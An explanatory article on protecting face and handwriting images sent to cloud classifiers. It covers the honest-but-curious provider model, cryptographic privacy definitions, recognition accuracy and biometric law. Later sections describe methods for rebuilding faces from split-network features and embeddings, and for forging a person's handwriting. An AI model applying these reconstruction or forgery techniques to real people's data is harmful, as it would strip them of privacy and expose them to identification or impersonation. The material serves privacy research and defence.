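# Detecting faces and handwriting in cloud image classifiers without exposing them to the service provider

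## What is a private image query, and who is the honest-but-curious provider?

A cloud image classifier is a program on a company's servers that receives a picture and returns a judgement about what it shows. It can check a signature for a bank, help an office decide whether to open a door for someone based on their face, or suggest names for the people in a snapshot on a social network. The company trains the program, runs it and charges customers for each picture. Amazon Rekognition and Google's Cloud Vision are two large examples.

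Many pictures sent to cloud image classifiers show a person's face or handwriting. *PrivEdge* (Shamsabadi, Gascón and colleagues, 2020) calls images with such content *private*. The picture a user submits is the *query image*, so a private image query is a request to classify a picture of an identifiable person's face or handwriting. In an ordinary service, the provider has to see the picture to classify it. Some research in cryptography and machine learning looks for ways to do this without revealing the picture to the provider.

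### One photo's path through an ordinary service

Suppose a woman photographs her brother holding a birthday card he has written, and an app on her phone sends the photo to a classifier in the cloud. The phone encrypts the photo so that anyone listening on the network can't read it, but the server then decrypts it into working memory. This step is hard to avoid with ordinary hardware. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes the company's cloud AI system, explains that powerful AI hardware in a data centre needs unencrypted access to the request. That rules out end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the intended recipient hold the keys.

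Inside the server the photo is a long list of numbers. Crop a face to 128 by 128 pixels with three colour values each, as Shamsabadi and colleagues did, and it becomes 49,152 numbers between 0 and 255. The simplest classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and squashes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Joye and Petitcolas (2019), in *PINFER*, a set of protocols for running classifiers on encrypted data, write this as

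ŷ = σ(θᵀx), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

where x is the list of input numbers, θ the list of weights and ŷ the answer, which one can read as the probability that the input belongs to a given class. The weights are the *model parameters*, the numbers learned in training that determine what the classifier outputs. A neural network repeats the multiply-and-add step through many layers, with a simple non-linear function after each. The intermediate numbers that come out of the layers before the final answer are the *features*.

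For faces, the useful features are often a *face embedding*, a short vector computed so that two pictures of the same person give similar vectors. AWS's *IndexFaces*, the manual page for a Rekognition command (AWS is Amazon's cloud business), describes how a commercial product does this. The service finds up to 100 faces in an image, extracts a feature vector from each and stores the vectors, but not the faces themselves, in a database. Later searches compare new faces with the stored vectors. So even if the brother's photo is gone, a search can still use his vector to identify him in a new image.

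The *output* is what the service sends back. According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*, each label comes with a confidence score from 0 to 100. A beach photo might get 99 for "Water" and 35 for "Palm Tree". The general labelling command leaves out labels scored below 50 unless the customer picks another threshold. The output for a face can be more personal, because a caller who asks for every attribute gets an estimated age range, gender and emotions, and whether the person has a beard or is smiling.

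How much of a query the provider keeps depends on the company. According to Google Cloud's *Data Usage FAQ*, last updated in August 2026, Cloud Vision processes immediate requests in memory and never writes the image to disk. It stores images from batch jobs briefly, typically deleting them right after processing and within a few hours at most. Google also temporarily logs some details of each request, such as its time and size, but does not train its models on the content. Amazon's terms are looser. The company may store images sent to Rekognition and use them to improve its AI products unless the customer opts out, and authorised employees can have access to them. Customers can also arrange for human reviewers to check low-confidence results.

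These policies on use matter, but they don't change what the company can access. While the service processes the photo, the company's machines hold the query image, the features, the parameters and the output in readable form, and the woman with the phone cannot check what happens to any of them.

### The honest-but-curious provider

Researchers usually assume that the provider is *honest-but-curious*, meaning that it runs the right model, follows every step of the protocol and returns the correct answer, but tries to learn all it can from the data it receives. Cryptographers also call such a provider *semi-honest* or *passive*.

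The honest-but-curious assumption covers more than a nosy firm. Ferreira, Rodrigues and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy-Preserving Content-Based Image Retrieval in the Cloud*, consider a single administrator who can read everything on disk, everything in memory and all the traffic in and out. They call this person malicious but model the cloud as honest but curious, because the administrator snoops without disturbing the service. Brown University's *Cloud Adversarial Models* similarly describes rogue employees, who in a public cloud can harm their employer's customers as well as their employer. CryptPad's *Threat Model*, written for an encrypted document editor, also mentions that an outside organisation hosting the software had to give law enforcement access to the (encrypted) data it held. Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek (2018), in *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation*,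 add the case of a participant whom everyone rightly trusts today but whose storage someone may later break into. In each case the service can work exactly as advertised, and the damage comes from what the machines held in readable form.

Protecting images from an outside hacker is a different problem from protecting them from the provider. Encryption in transit, firewalls, and access control are meant to keep outsiders out of the exchange between user and service, but they don't restrain the provider, which has the decryption keys and owns the firewall. However, a hacker who copies the server's contents gets what the provider had, so a design that reveals less to the provider also limits what the hacker can steal.

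### What it means to learn nothing

"The provider learns nothing" is hard to define exactly. The provider may already know that most pictures from a birthday-card app contain faces, and in some services it has to learn the answer to act on it. Evans and colleagues also warn against listing forbidden leaks one at a time, since nobody can tell when the list is complete. Cryptographers instead compare two worlds. In the *ideal world*, a perfectly trustworthy outsider collects everybody's inputs, does the computation and hands each party its result. In the *real world*, the parties exchange messages without such an outsider. The real protocol is secure if nobody gains more by taking part in it than they would in the ideal world.

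Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, a tutorial on proofs of this type, sets out the exact version. A party's *view* consists of its own input, its own random numbers and every message it received. Whatever the party could ever work out, it has to work out from its view. Say the provider's input is the model θ and the user's input is the photo x, and write f₁(θ, x) for the result that the provider should get. The protocol is private against the provider if there is an efficient algorithm S, the *simulator*, for which

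S(θ, f₁(θ, x)) ≈ view₁(θ, x) for every θ and x

The sign ≈ means that no efficient program can tell the two sides apart except with negligible probability, which shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial as the keys get longer. The simulator is not given x, so if it can produce a convincing fake of everything the provider received, then the provider learned nothing from the real messages that it could not have computed alone.

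The ordinary service does not meet this definition. If only the user should get the answer, f₁ is empty. The provider receives the photo itself, so the simulator would have to produce this particular photo of the brother from nothing but the model's parameters. The program that checks the fake can be given x, so it only has to compare the two pictures.

Next, suppose the phone adds a fresh random number to every pixel value, wrapping round at 256, and never shares the random numbers. The provider receives only noise, which the simulator can generate too, so this scheme meets the privacy condition. But the provider can no longer classify the photo. This is why Lindell's definition, in the version for functions without randomness, also requires *correctness*, meaning that the right answer must come out except with negligible probability. Sending the photo itself meets only that second condition.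 Meeting both is harder, but two methods can do it. *Secure multi-party computation* lets several parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs, and *homomorphic encryption* lets a server add and multiply values it cannot decrypt.

The definition allows the provider to learn anything its output reveals, because the simulator receives that output. Even a "classifier" whose agreed output to the provider was the whole photo would pass, so somebody has to judge separately whether the agreed result is harmless. Evans and colleagues treat colluding parties as one adversary who pools all their views. A protocol that splits a photo into two random-looking pieces and gives one to each of two servers can therefore be private against each server alone but offer no privacy if they collude.

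All of this also assumes that the provider follows the rules. A *malicious* provider breaks them whenever that helps it. Lindell calls the semi-honest model very weak by comparison, because a party that merely picks its random numbers in a non-random way may be able to break some protocols completely. His example is *oblivious transfer*, a building block in which one party has two secret bits and another party collects one of them without the owner finding out which. The receiver sends two values, one prepared so that it can unlock the matching bit and one drawn at random so that it can't unlock the other. A receiver that prepares both values the first way gets both bits, and the owner cannot detect it. A malicious party can also swap its input, which for an image service would mean running a different model from the agreed one.

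The weaker, honest-but-curious assumption allows simpler protocols that still prevent accidental leakage. Lindell thinks this can be enough when the parties basically trust each other but want no record of their data kept elsewhere. The assumption seems reasonable for a large cloud company with contracts and a reputation to protect. It fits poorly when an intruder controls the server, rather than having only copied its files. PrivEdge, PINFER and the image store of Ferreira and colleagues all assume an honest-but-curious provider, and their guarantees hold only under that assumption.

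### Whose model, whose secrets

Which data needs protecting, and from whom, depends a lot on where the model came from.

The provider often owns the model and its parameters, θ, while the user has the picture. Joye and Petitcolas treat each as honest but curious towards the other: the provider would like to know what is in the picture, and the user would like a free copy of the model. They list three goals in order of importance. The provider should learn nothing about the input, the provider should not learn the answer either, and the user should learn no more about the model than the answers reveal. Even if the last goal is met, every answer reveals a little about θ. Joye and Petitcolas regard this as unavoidable and suggest rounding the answers or adding noise to limit it.

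In other services **a customer supplies the model**, or the images to train one, and the provider hosts it. Amazon's Custom Labels is close to this. The customer sends labelled examples, one or two for a distinctive logo and perhaps hundreds for a subtle one, and rents computing capacity to run the resulting model. Amazon directs customers to its other commands for work with faces. In these services the model's parameters are the customer's secret, and the provider might exploit them. The customer's own users are a third party, and they may never have heard of the provider. Amazon's FAQ offers sample wording for customers to show them, which says that a service provider may collect, store and use their biometric data.

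The hardest arrangement is when users jointly supply the training images. If a thousand people each contribute pictures of their own face, the model's parameters are derived from private images. The simple approach is for the company to collect all the pictures. Shamsabadi and colleagues cite Facebook, which asked users for their private images to use as a training set. In PrivEdge, each person instead trains a small model at home on their own pictures, and the company never gets those parameters in readable form. Users also need protection from one another, because any of them could be honest but curious, and some could be working with the company.

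### The private-image filter

PrivEdge applies this last arrangement to a filter for social networks. When somebody uploads a picture, the filter checks whether it shows another registered person's face or handwriting, and if so, the service refuses to publish it. The filter is meant to let people control which pictures of themselves others share.

Suppose N people register. One of them, uₙ, submits an image X, and the filter checks whether X contains private content of any other registered person uᵢ, where i ≠ n. It returns one of the N identities or "unknown". If the sister uploads the birthday photo and her brother has registered, the filter should return the brother. Because he is not the uploader, the service blocks the picture, provided the match is closer than a set threshold. If he uploads it himself, it goes through. It also goes through if he never registered, since the filter has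 nothing to compare his face with. A lax threshold blocks pictures of strangers who look a bit like him, while a strict one misses real pictures of him.

Privacy is difficult here because a filter that can recognise the brother must contain something derived from his face, and it has to examine every upload, including the pictures nobody should see. Shamsabadi and colleagues want the images and the models to stay secret until the filter has classified an image as non-private, at which point the uploader is going to publish it anyway. PrivEdge does this by splitting the picture and the parameters between the service provider and a second organisation, the *regulator*, on the assumption that the two never collude. The service still has to receive the verdict to act on it, so whoever blocks the photo learns that it matched the brother. A filter like this therefore cannot meet the second of Joye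 and Petitcolas's goals.

YouTube already has a related commercial feature. Rijo (2026), in *Likeness detection*, describes how it scans new uploads for the face of a person who has enrolled. The feature targets AI-altered videos, and the enrolled person can review the matches and request their removal. YouTube can now also block matches. The feature aims to protect people from other uploaders, and YouTube can already read the videos because it hosts them.

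If one company ran the birthday-photo filter in the same way, with no protection against itself, it would hold four things:

| What the provider holds | What it is in the filter | Who is harmed if the provider studies it |
|---|---|---|
| Query image | The photo the sister uploads | The sister, and everyone whose face or writing is in the photo, including people who never registered |
| Features | The numbers computed from the photo, such as a face embedding | The people in the photo, whom the provider could match against other pictures |
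| Model parameters | The numbers that let the filter recognise the brother | The registered people whose pictures trained it; in other services, a customer who supplied the model |
| Output | "Matches the brother", or "unknown" | The brother and the sister, because the provider learns who has pictures of whom |

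## What can be learned from a picture of a face or of handwriting?

The sister's birthday photo shows her brother's face and his handwriting on the card. A provider that can view the photo can identify him from his face. It can also read his message and, if it has other samples of his handwriting, work out that he wrote it.

### Matching a face against a gallery

A face-matching service compares the embedding of a new face with those in its *gallery*, a database of embeddings stored with names or account numbers. De Micheli, Hafiz and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight, Practical Encrypted Face Recognition with GPU Support*, describe the usual measure, cosine similarity:

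cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| |b|)

Here |a| is the length of the vector a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Two pictures of the same person should score close to 1.

Real embeddings often have 512 numbers, but three are enough for an example. Suppose the face in a new photo gives q = (2, 2, 1), and the gallery holds the brother as (2, 1, 2), a cousin as (2, −1, 2) and a stranger as (1, −2, 2). Every vector has length 3, so each sum of products is divided by 9:

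- brother: (4 + 2 + 2) / 9 = 0.89
- cousin: (4 − 2 + 2) / 9 = 0.44
- stranger: (2 − 4 + 2) / 9 = 0

With a threshold of 0.6, the service names the brother. If he had never enrolled, the closest match would be the cousin, at 0.44, and the service would answer "unknown". With a threshold of 0.4, it would wrongly name the cousin instead. In *Face Recognition*, a slide talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother (2026) treats the threshold as a policy choice for the system's owner. A detective may set it to zero and look through the top eight candidates, but a system that acts without human review needs a high threshold.

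One stored picture of the brother is enough to find him in later photos. The network doesn't need retraining, because it learned from other people's pictures how to tell faces apart and can do this for anyone. Storing the vectors takes little space. At four bytes per number, 512 numbers take up two kilobytes, so a million people fit into about two gigabytes. The provider doesn't need his name at the start. It can store an unknown face today and attach a name when the same face turns up on a labelled account. An attacker may even be able to rebuild a recognisable face from the stored vector.

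Grother tested face recognition on photos of himself. He enrolled a 2004 portrait in a gallery with 12 million other people and searched it with his other photos, using ten algorithms. Pictures from as late as 2021 returned the portrait as the top candidate with a high score, and so did a 2014 picture in full profile. A few harder pictures gave weak matches or none. The test covered only one person, but the gallery was about as large as a big national database.

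### How accurate is face recognition now?

NIST runs the best-known public tests of face recognition. Developers submit algorithms, and NIST runs them on photographs it keeps private. In *verification*, an algorithm decides whether two pictures show the same person, and in *identification*, it searches a gallery for one face. In either task, it can miss a true match or report a false one.

A provider doesn't need the best algorithm on the market to match faces accurately. In NIST's March 2026 verification results, the algorithm ranked 112th of more than 350 on border photographs missed only 1.08% of true pairs at a threshold that let through one false match in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. For identification, NEC's algorithm reached 99.88% accuracy against 12 million mugshots in the January 2024 edition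 of NIST's tests, according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score*.

The leading results have changed since then. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, announced in August that it had cut its errors in searches of visa and border photographs by more than 40% from its 2025 entry. In the September edition, a little-known American developer, TrueSight Laboratories, rose sharply in the identification rankings, as Singal (2026) reported in *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality*.

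These figures come from fairly cooperative photographs. According to Grother, a search with a recent leading algorithm will succeed if the person is in the gallery, the stored picture is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image and its quality is reasonable. Children's pictures go out of date quickly. One 2024 algorithm, searching 1.6 million people, missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose stored picture was taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that accuracy is much lower on surveillance images of people who aren't cooperating. Accuracy on social network snapshots probably falls somewhere in between.

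False matches become more common as the gallery grows. If each comparison with the wrong person passes the threshold with probability f, a search through N people produces N × f false matches on average. If f is one in a million, a photo filter with a thousand registered users would wrongly match about one upload in a thousand. With a million registered users, it would average one false match for every face it checked, so it would need a much stricter threshold and miss more pictures of registered users.

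The value of f also differs between groups of people. In Grother's figures for men aged 20 to 35, one algorithm with a single worldwide threshold falsely matched about one in 24,000 pairs of Eastern Europeans and one in 1,550 pairs of West Africans. In 2019 NIST tested nearly 200 algorithms on more than 18 million images and found that the accuracy of most algorithms differed between demographic groups, according to its *Face Technology Evaluations*. Singal (2026) noted in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the gaps persisted in the September 2026 verification results.

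### What a face reveals without a name

A provider can learn from a face even without a gallery of known faces to compare it with. Amazon, for example, estimates age, gender and emotions. NIST tests age estimation separately from recognition, and in its 2024 report the lowest average error on visa photographs was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 years in 2014. *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends* (Singal, 2026) reports that the best algorithm varies with the group, the image resolution and the relevant age limit.

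Gender classifiers can be much less accurate for some groups than for others. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial classifiers and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Race classifiers also exist, and *FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2021) provides 108,501 pictures labelled with seven race groups for training them. Annotators chose the labels by looking at the pictures, so a classifier trained on them predicts how other people would label a face, which may differ from how the person would describe themselves. A wrong guess can still harm the person if the provider acts on it.

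### The text and the hand

Handwriting carries two kinds of information. The *text* is the words themselves, which a provider can extract with the kind of software that reads addresses on envelopes. The *hand* is how the person forms the words, including the slant, the spacing, and the joins between letters. A shopping list has harmless text but still shows the hand. An anonymous complaint may endanger its writer through both. In evaluating PrivEdge, Shamsabadi and colleagues treat recognising a handwritten letter and identifying its writer as separate tasks.

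*Writer identification* means naming the person who wrote a sample, regardless of the text. A typical system scales the image of one line of text to a standard height and cuts it into overlapping patches. A neural network scores each patch for every known writer, and the system averages the scores and names the writer with the highest average. Because the patches contain different letters, the network has to rely on writing habits that persist across words.

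Writer identification is usually tested on IAM, a collection of English passages that 657 people copied out by hand. *DeepWriter* (Xing and Qiao, 2016) identified the writer of a single sentence correctly 97.03% of the time among all 657 people, and 99.01% among 301 of them. *FragNet* (He and Schomaker, 2020) was right about 85% of the time from a single word. Shamsabadi and colleagues also use IAM, but with the data under secret sharing.

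Those percentages somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice. In the test, the writer is always one of the 657, but a provider looking at a stranger's card can't assume that the writer is in its set. Also, 356 of the IAM writers supplied only one page, so a test on all 657 has to use different lines of the same page for training and testing for more than half of them. The network can then use traces of the pen or the scan as well as the handwriting. Handwriting has had no test like NIST's with 12 million faces, and it would be rash to assume that writer identification works at that scale. It may work well enough to identify which of 200 employees wrote a note.

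### Imitating the hand and guessing at the writer

Software can also imitate a person's handwriting. In *Handwriting Transformers*, Bhunia, Khan and colleagues (2021) gave a network 15 sample words from a person whose writing was not in its training data, and it produced new words in that person's style. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) needed only one sample in *One-DM*, so by that standard the birthday card would be enough. Their method emphasizes the fine edges of the strokes, which show slant and letter joins, and they report better results than earlier methods that used more than ten samples.

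The researchers judged the copies mainly by how closely the images resemble real ones. This is an easier test than fooling a forensic examiner, who can also look at ink and pressure on the paper. But people would see many forgeries, such as a scanned letter or a photographed note, only on a screen.

Inferring the writer's traits works much less well. Al Maadeed and Hassaine (2014), in *Automatic Prediction of Age, Gender, and Nationality in Offline Handwriting*, predicted gender correctly about 74% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. Inferring health is more worrying. Drotár and colleagues (2016) distinguished 37 people with Parkinson's disease from 38 healthy people with 81.3% accuracy, but they used a tablet to record the pen's movement and pressure, which a photo of a card doesn't capture directly. On this evidence, a photo of handwriting reveals less about the writer's traits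 than a photo of a face does.

### Why MNIST is a weak stand-in

Many papers on encrypted classification mention private handwriting in the introduction and then test on MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale images of single handwritten digits. For example, *Privacy-Preserving Outsourced Artificial Neural Network Training for Secure Image Classification* (2022) gives handwritten characters and faces as examples of private images, and its experiments use two MNIST datasets.

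The first problem with MNIST is that its labels record which digit a picture shows but not who wrote it. Yadav and Bottou (2019) had to trace the digits back to the original files to recover the writers. A high score on MNIST therefore shows that a system can read digits, but not whether it can recognise a person's handwriting. A picture of a single digit also contains hardly any text to protect.

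The other problem is that MNIST images are small and easy to classify. Each has 28 × 28 = 784 numbers, while the face crops in PrivEdge have 49,152, about 63 times as many. Every multiplication adds time in encrypted computation, so a fast result on MNIST is a poor guide to how long a face would take. A single layer of multiply-and-add steps gets roughly nine MNIST digits in ten right. Encrypted systems often replace a network's non-linear functions with simple polynomials, and the resulting loss of accuracy may not show up on such an easy task. MNIST is fine for checking that a protocol computes correctly, or for comparing two protocols on the same small network, but evidence about private images has to come from faces and from handwriting with known writers.

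### When the law counts a picture as biometric

Under Article 4(14) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, biometric data are personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm the person's unique identification. Facial images are one of the article's two examples, but Recital 51 adds that a photograph counts only when it is processed by a specific technical means that allows unique identification or authentication. A birthday photo in a storage folder is thus ordinary personal data, and it becomes biometric data once a service computes a face embedding to identify who is in it. Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data to identify someone uniquely, with exceptions such as explicit consent, which someone who uploads a photo of her brother cannot give for him.

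Article 3(34) of the EU AI Act of 2024 uses nearly the same words but leaves out the condition about unique identification. Its literal wording also covers software that estimates age or mood from a face without identifying anyone, although under Recital 14 it should be read in the light of the GDPR. Article 5 bans building face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or CCTV. It also bans sorting individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation, but this list does not include age or gender.

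Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 limits the term "biometric identifier" to retina or iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. It expressly excludes photographs, writing samples and written signatures. A company needs a written release before collecting an identifier, and people can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one.

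In *Rivera v. Google* (2017), Google argued that Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act doesn't cover face templates made from photographs, because it doesn't cover photographs. In an early ruling, the federal judge disagreed, reasoning that a template is itself a scan of face geometry and that the Act covers such scans however a company obtains them.

That reasoning does not protect handwriting. The Act does not list scans of handwriting, and it also excludes information derived from excluded items. Features computed from a writing sample therefore seem to fall entirely outside the Act. In Illinois, a company could build a gallery of writers without the written release that a gallery of faces requires.

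EU law treats faces and handwriting more equally. Handwriting is a behavioural characteristic, so features that a service computes from it to identify the writer fit the GDPR's definition of biometric data. The EU's data protection authorities gave the handwritten signature as an example of biometric data in a 2007 opinion. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's exam answers are personal data and observed that a handwritten script also contains information about the candidate's handwriting. It did not have to decide whether that information was biometric. Handwriting still has weaker protection because the AI Act's ban on scraping applies to facial images, and a company that scraped pictures of handwriting to build a writer database would be subject only to the general rules.

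## Can the provider rebuild the image from extracted features?

A phone app could keep a photo on the device and upload only features computed from it, which the provider could use to finish the classification. The features would look like meaningless numbers to anyone who opened the upload. But they have to carry enough information to recognise the person in the photo, and researchers have repeatedly reconstructed recognisable pictures from such features.

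### What the phone sends instead of the photo

In *split inference*, the phone runs the first layers of the neural network and the server runs the rest. The phone's layers, f, turn the photo x into a list of features, h = f(x), which the phone sends to the server. *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019) gives two reasons for splitting the network: a phone may lack the computing power, storage and battery to run all of it, and the features can be much smaller than the photo. The phone usually does a small share of the work. In *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the two layers on the device did about 10% of the computation.

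The phone can also run an entire face recognition network and upload only the final embedding, perhaps 512 numbers instead of the 49,152 in the face crop.

Both designs rely on the network discarding the picture as it computes the answer, but early layers discard little. A convolutional layer, the usual first step in image networks, computes each output number from a small patch of the picture and keeps the patches in the same arrangement, so its output resembles a stack of filtered copies of the photo. A fully connected layer hides more because each of its outputs mixes numbers from the whole picture.

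A *reconstruction attack* rebuilds the query image from its features h. An honest-but-curious provider can carry one out while following the protocol, since it only needs to save h and work on it later. He et al. call this model inversion, a term that more often means recovering training faces from a trained model.

### Searching for a picture that fits

One kind of attack treats the problem as a search. The provider looks for an image x′ whose features come as close as possible to the ones it received:

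x′ = argminₓ ‖f(x) − h‖² + λR(x)

The first term measures how far the candidate's features are from h. The second, R(x), is large for images that look unnatural, and λ sets its weight.

A two-pixel picture shows why R is used. Suppose the pixels are 6 and 4, and the phone sends their sum and difference, 10 and 2. Only one picture fits, so the provider recovers it exactly. If the phone sends only the sum, (6, 4), (9, 1) and many other pairs fit equally well. A rule that prefers smooth pictures picks (5, 5), which is wrong but close to the original.

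He and colleagues used *total variation* for R, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Their search starts from a plain grey image. At each step it runs the candidate through f, compares the features with h and slightly adjusts every pixel to reduce the total. They used 500 steps for early layers and 5,000 for later ones.

To compute the nudges, the attacker needs the parameters of the network layers that run on the phone. A provider that trained the network and wrote the app can easily get them. Other services build on published image networks, whose parameters anyone can download.

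### Training a network to undo the layers

The other kind of attack trains an *inverse network*, g, which turns features into an image. The attacker collects images x₁ to xₘ, gets the features f(xᵢ) of each and trains g to minimize the average of ‖g(f(xᵢ)) − xᵢ‖².

The attacker can train g without knowing the parameters of the phone's layers. It needs *query access*, meaning it can feed images of its choice into those layers and see the outputs, and a supply of images similar to the ones it wants to rebuild. Public face collections would do for a service that handles faces. Training takes a while, but g then rebuilds each image in a single pass, whereas the search starts again for every photo.

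He and colleagues also tested an attacker who doesn't know the parameters of the phone's half of the network and can't query it. The attacker has the server's half and some similar labelled images. It trains a substitute for the phone's half until the substitute and the server's half together classify correctly, then runs the search on the substitute.

### How much the depth of the cut matters

He and colleagues scored their reconstructions in two ways that later papers still use. *Peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR) depends only on the mean squared error (MSE) between corresponding pixel values:

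PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

A higher PSNR means the rebuilt image is closer to the original. If every pixel value is off by 25.5, a tenth of the full range, the PSNR is 20 decibels. *Structural similarity* (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure, and is 1 for identical images. He and colleagues regarded images with an SSIM below 0.3 as unrecognisable.

They cut a network with six convolutional layers at different depths and attacked it with CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. These are the SSIM scores:

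| What the attacker has | Cut after layer 1 | Cut after layer 4 | Cut after layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters of the phone's layers (search) | 0.996 | 0.694 | 0.163 |
| Query access and similar images (inverse network) | 0.999 | 0.680 | 0.220 |
| Query access and random noise for images (inverse network) | 1.000 | 0.293 | 0.044 |
| Similar images and the network's structure, no queries (substitute) | 0.915 | 0.172 | 0.010 |

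Every attacker could rebuild the image from features taken after one layer of the network. After four layers, an attacker without the network's parameters did about as well as one who had them, if it could query the network and had images similar to the training images, though not the training images themselves. After six layers, the attacks recovered nothing recognisable.

In a further test on MNIST digits, reconstruction quality dropped sharply at the first fully connected layer, so He and colleagues recommended keeping at least one such layer on the device. Fully connected layers come last and usually run in the cloud, so following this advice means running all the convolutional layers on the device too.

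Their tests used digits and small objects, but no faces. Faces are, if anything, easier to attack. Xia and colleagues cut a network after two convolutional layers and rebuilt pictures from FaceScrub, a collection of face photographs, with a mean squared error of 0.0011 for pixel values from 0 to 1, which is a PSNR of nearly 30 decibels.

### Attackers that know what pictures look like

Later attacks mostly improved R, the part that favours natural images. Total variation only rewards smoothness. According to *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025), *Likelihood Maximization* instead uses a neural network to keep the candidate close to natural images. GLASS (2023) searches only among images a face generator can produce, so every candidate is a plausible face.

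*DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025) uses a *diffusion model*, a network trained to turn random noise into realistic pictures in many small steps. The attacker is an honest-but-curious server that knows the phone's layers. The attack starts from pure noise. At each step the diffusion model estimates the clean picture, and the attacker runs that estimate through f and measures how far its features are from h. The next step moves towards a picture whose features are closer to h. The diffusion model keeps the result realistic, while matching h steers it towards the particular photo.

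DRAG attacks a 12-layer version of CLIP, a widely used published image network. With the cut after layer 3, the older search methods also did very well. With the cut after layer 12, the last layer, DRAG reached 0.67 on multi-scale SSIM, compared with 0.39 for the search of He and colleagues and 0.24 for GLASS. For networks of this kind, a late cut is therefore much weaker protection than the 2019 results suggested.

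The sample was only ten pictures from each of three collections, including the face collection FFHQ. On the faces, DRAG did about as well as GLASS, although GLASS had a generator made specifically for faces and DRAG used a general-purpose one. The choice of diffusion model does matter, since the score at layer 12 fell to 0.40 with a model trained only on photographs of bedrooms.

*DecoyFace* (2026) reviews attacks that rebuild images from extracted features and concludes that intermediate features are enough to recover identifiable faces in split face recognition. One of these attacks, from 2025, needs little training data and no access to the network's internals.

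### Why a poor score can still identify a person

Pixel scores penalise differences that don't matter for recognising someone. PSNR falls if a face moves a few pixels to the left or the room gets darker, although the person is just as recognisable. The old portrait of Grother that matched photos taken up to 17 years later would score badly against them pixel by pixel.

Scores based on squared error, such as PSNR, also favor blurry reconstructions. Xia and colleagues point out that the guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all the pictures that could have produced the features, weighted by how likely each one is. Averaging many similar faces produces a blurry one. An attacker who instead generates one sharp, plausible face will often get a worse PSNR but a more useful picture.

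A reconstruction can score slightly worse on pixel or structural similarity and still score better on recognisable content. In *What Your Features Reveal* (2025), running the diffusion process for more steps slightly lowered the PSNR but raised the scores for recognisable content. Lei and colleagues compared a plain inverse network with a version of DRAG that starts from the inverse network's output. At layer 12, the inverse network was slightly ahead on structural similarity, 0.74 against 0.73. They also compared the pictures using DINO, an image network whose features reflect what a picture shows more than its exact pixels. On this measure, where 1 means that the features point in the same direction, the inverse network scored 0.67 and the DRAG version scored 0.95.

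Many papers also report LPIPS, another distance between network features. A lower value means the two images are more alike. LPIPS matches human judgement of similarity better than PSNR does, but it doesn't measure identity either.

For faces, the direct test is whether a face recogniser matches the rebuilt picture to the person. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) does this with a different recogniser from the one under attack. That matters because the attacked network can match an image to the person even when the image doesn't look like them.

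A sharp reconstruction can also be misleading. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (2026) notes that network layers usually lose information, so an attack has to invent whatever details the features don't determine. The resulting face may be sharp but have the wrong nose, so it doesn't prove that the provider has found the right person unless a recogniser or someone who knows them confirms it.

### Rebuilding a face from its embedding

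Face embeddings need separate treatment because they contain so little of the picture. An embedding of 512 numbers cannot determine the background, the lighting and a birthday card in someone's hand, but it does preserve the person's identity. An attack called *template inversion* generates a face from a stored embedding.

In *LBFTI* (2026), the attacker needs the embedding and the ability to run its own face images through the recogniser and collect the results. The provider normally has both. The attack succeeds if the recogniser scores the rebuilt face above the threshold for a match.

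Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, start with a published diffusion model that generates a portrait from an embedding, but only if the embedding comes from one particular face recogniser. To use embeddings from another recogniser, they run public face pictures through both and train a small network to convert the other recogniser's embeddings into the kind the model accepts. They can then turn a leaked embedding into a portrait in under three seconds.

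Han and colleagues tried this on 1,000 images of people who were not in the training data and tested the rebuilt faces on four other recognisers. With one common target network, the recognisers accepted the rebuilt faces as the right person 84% of the time on average, compared with 7.5% without the translation step. They also attacked four recognition systems designed to protect privacy. The acceptance rate was about the same for three of them, at 83% to 84%, and 68% for the fourth. They observe that most such systems hide the input image but leave the embedding unprotected.

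The threshold was lenient and accepted one stranger in a hundred as a match, so these figures overstate how well a rebuilt face would work in a search through millions of faces. The average also fell to 63% on embeddings from low-resolution photographs.

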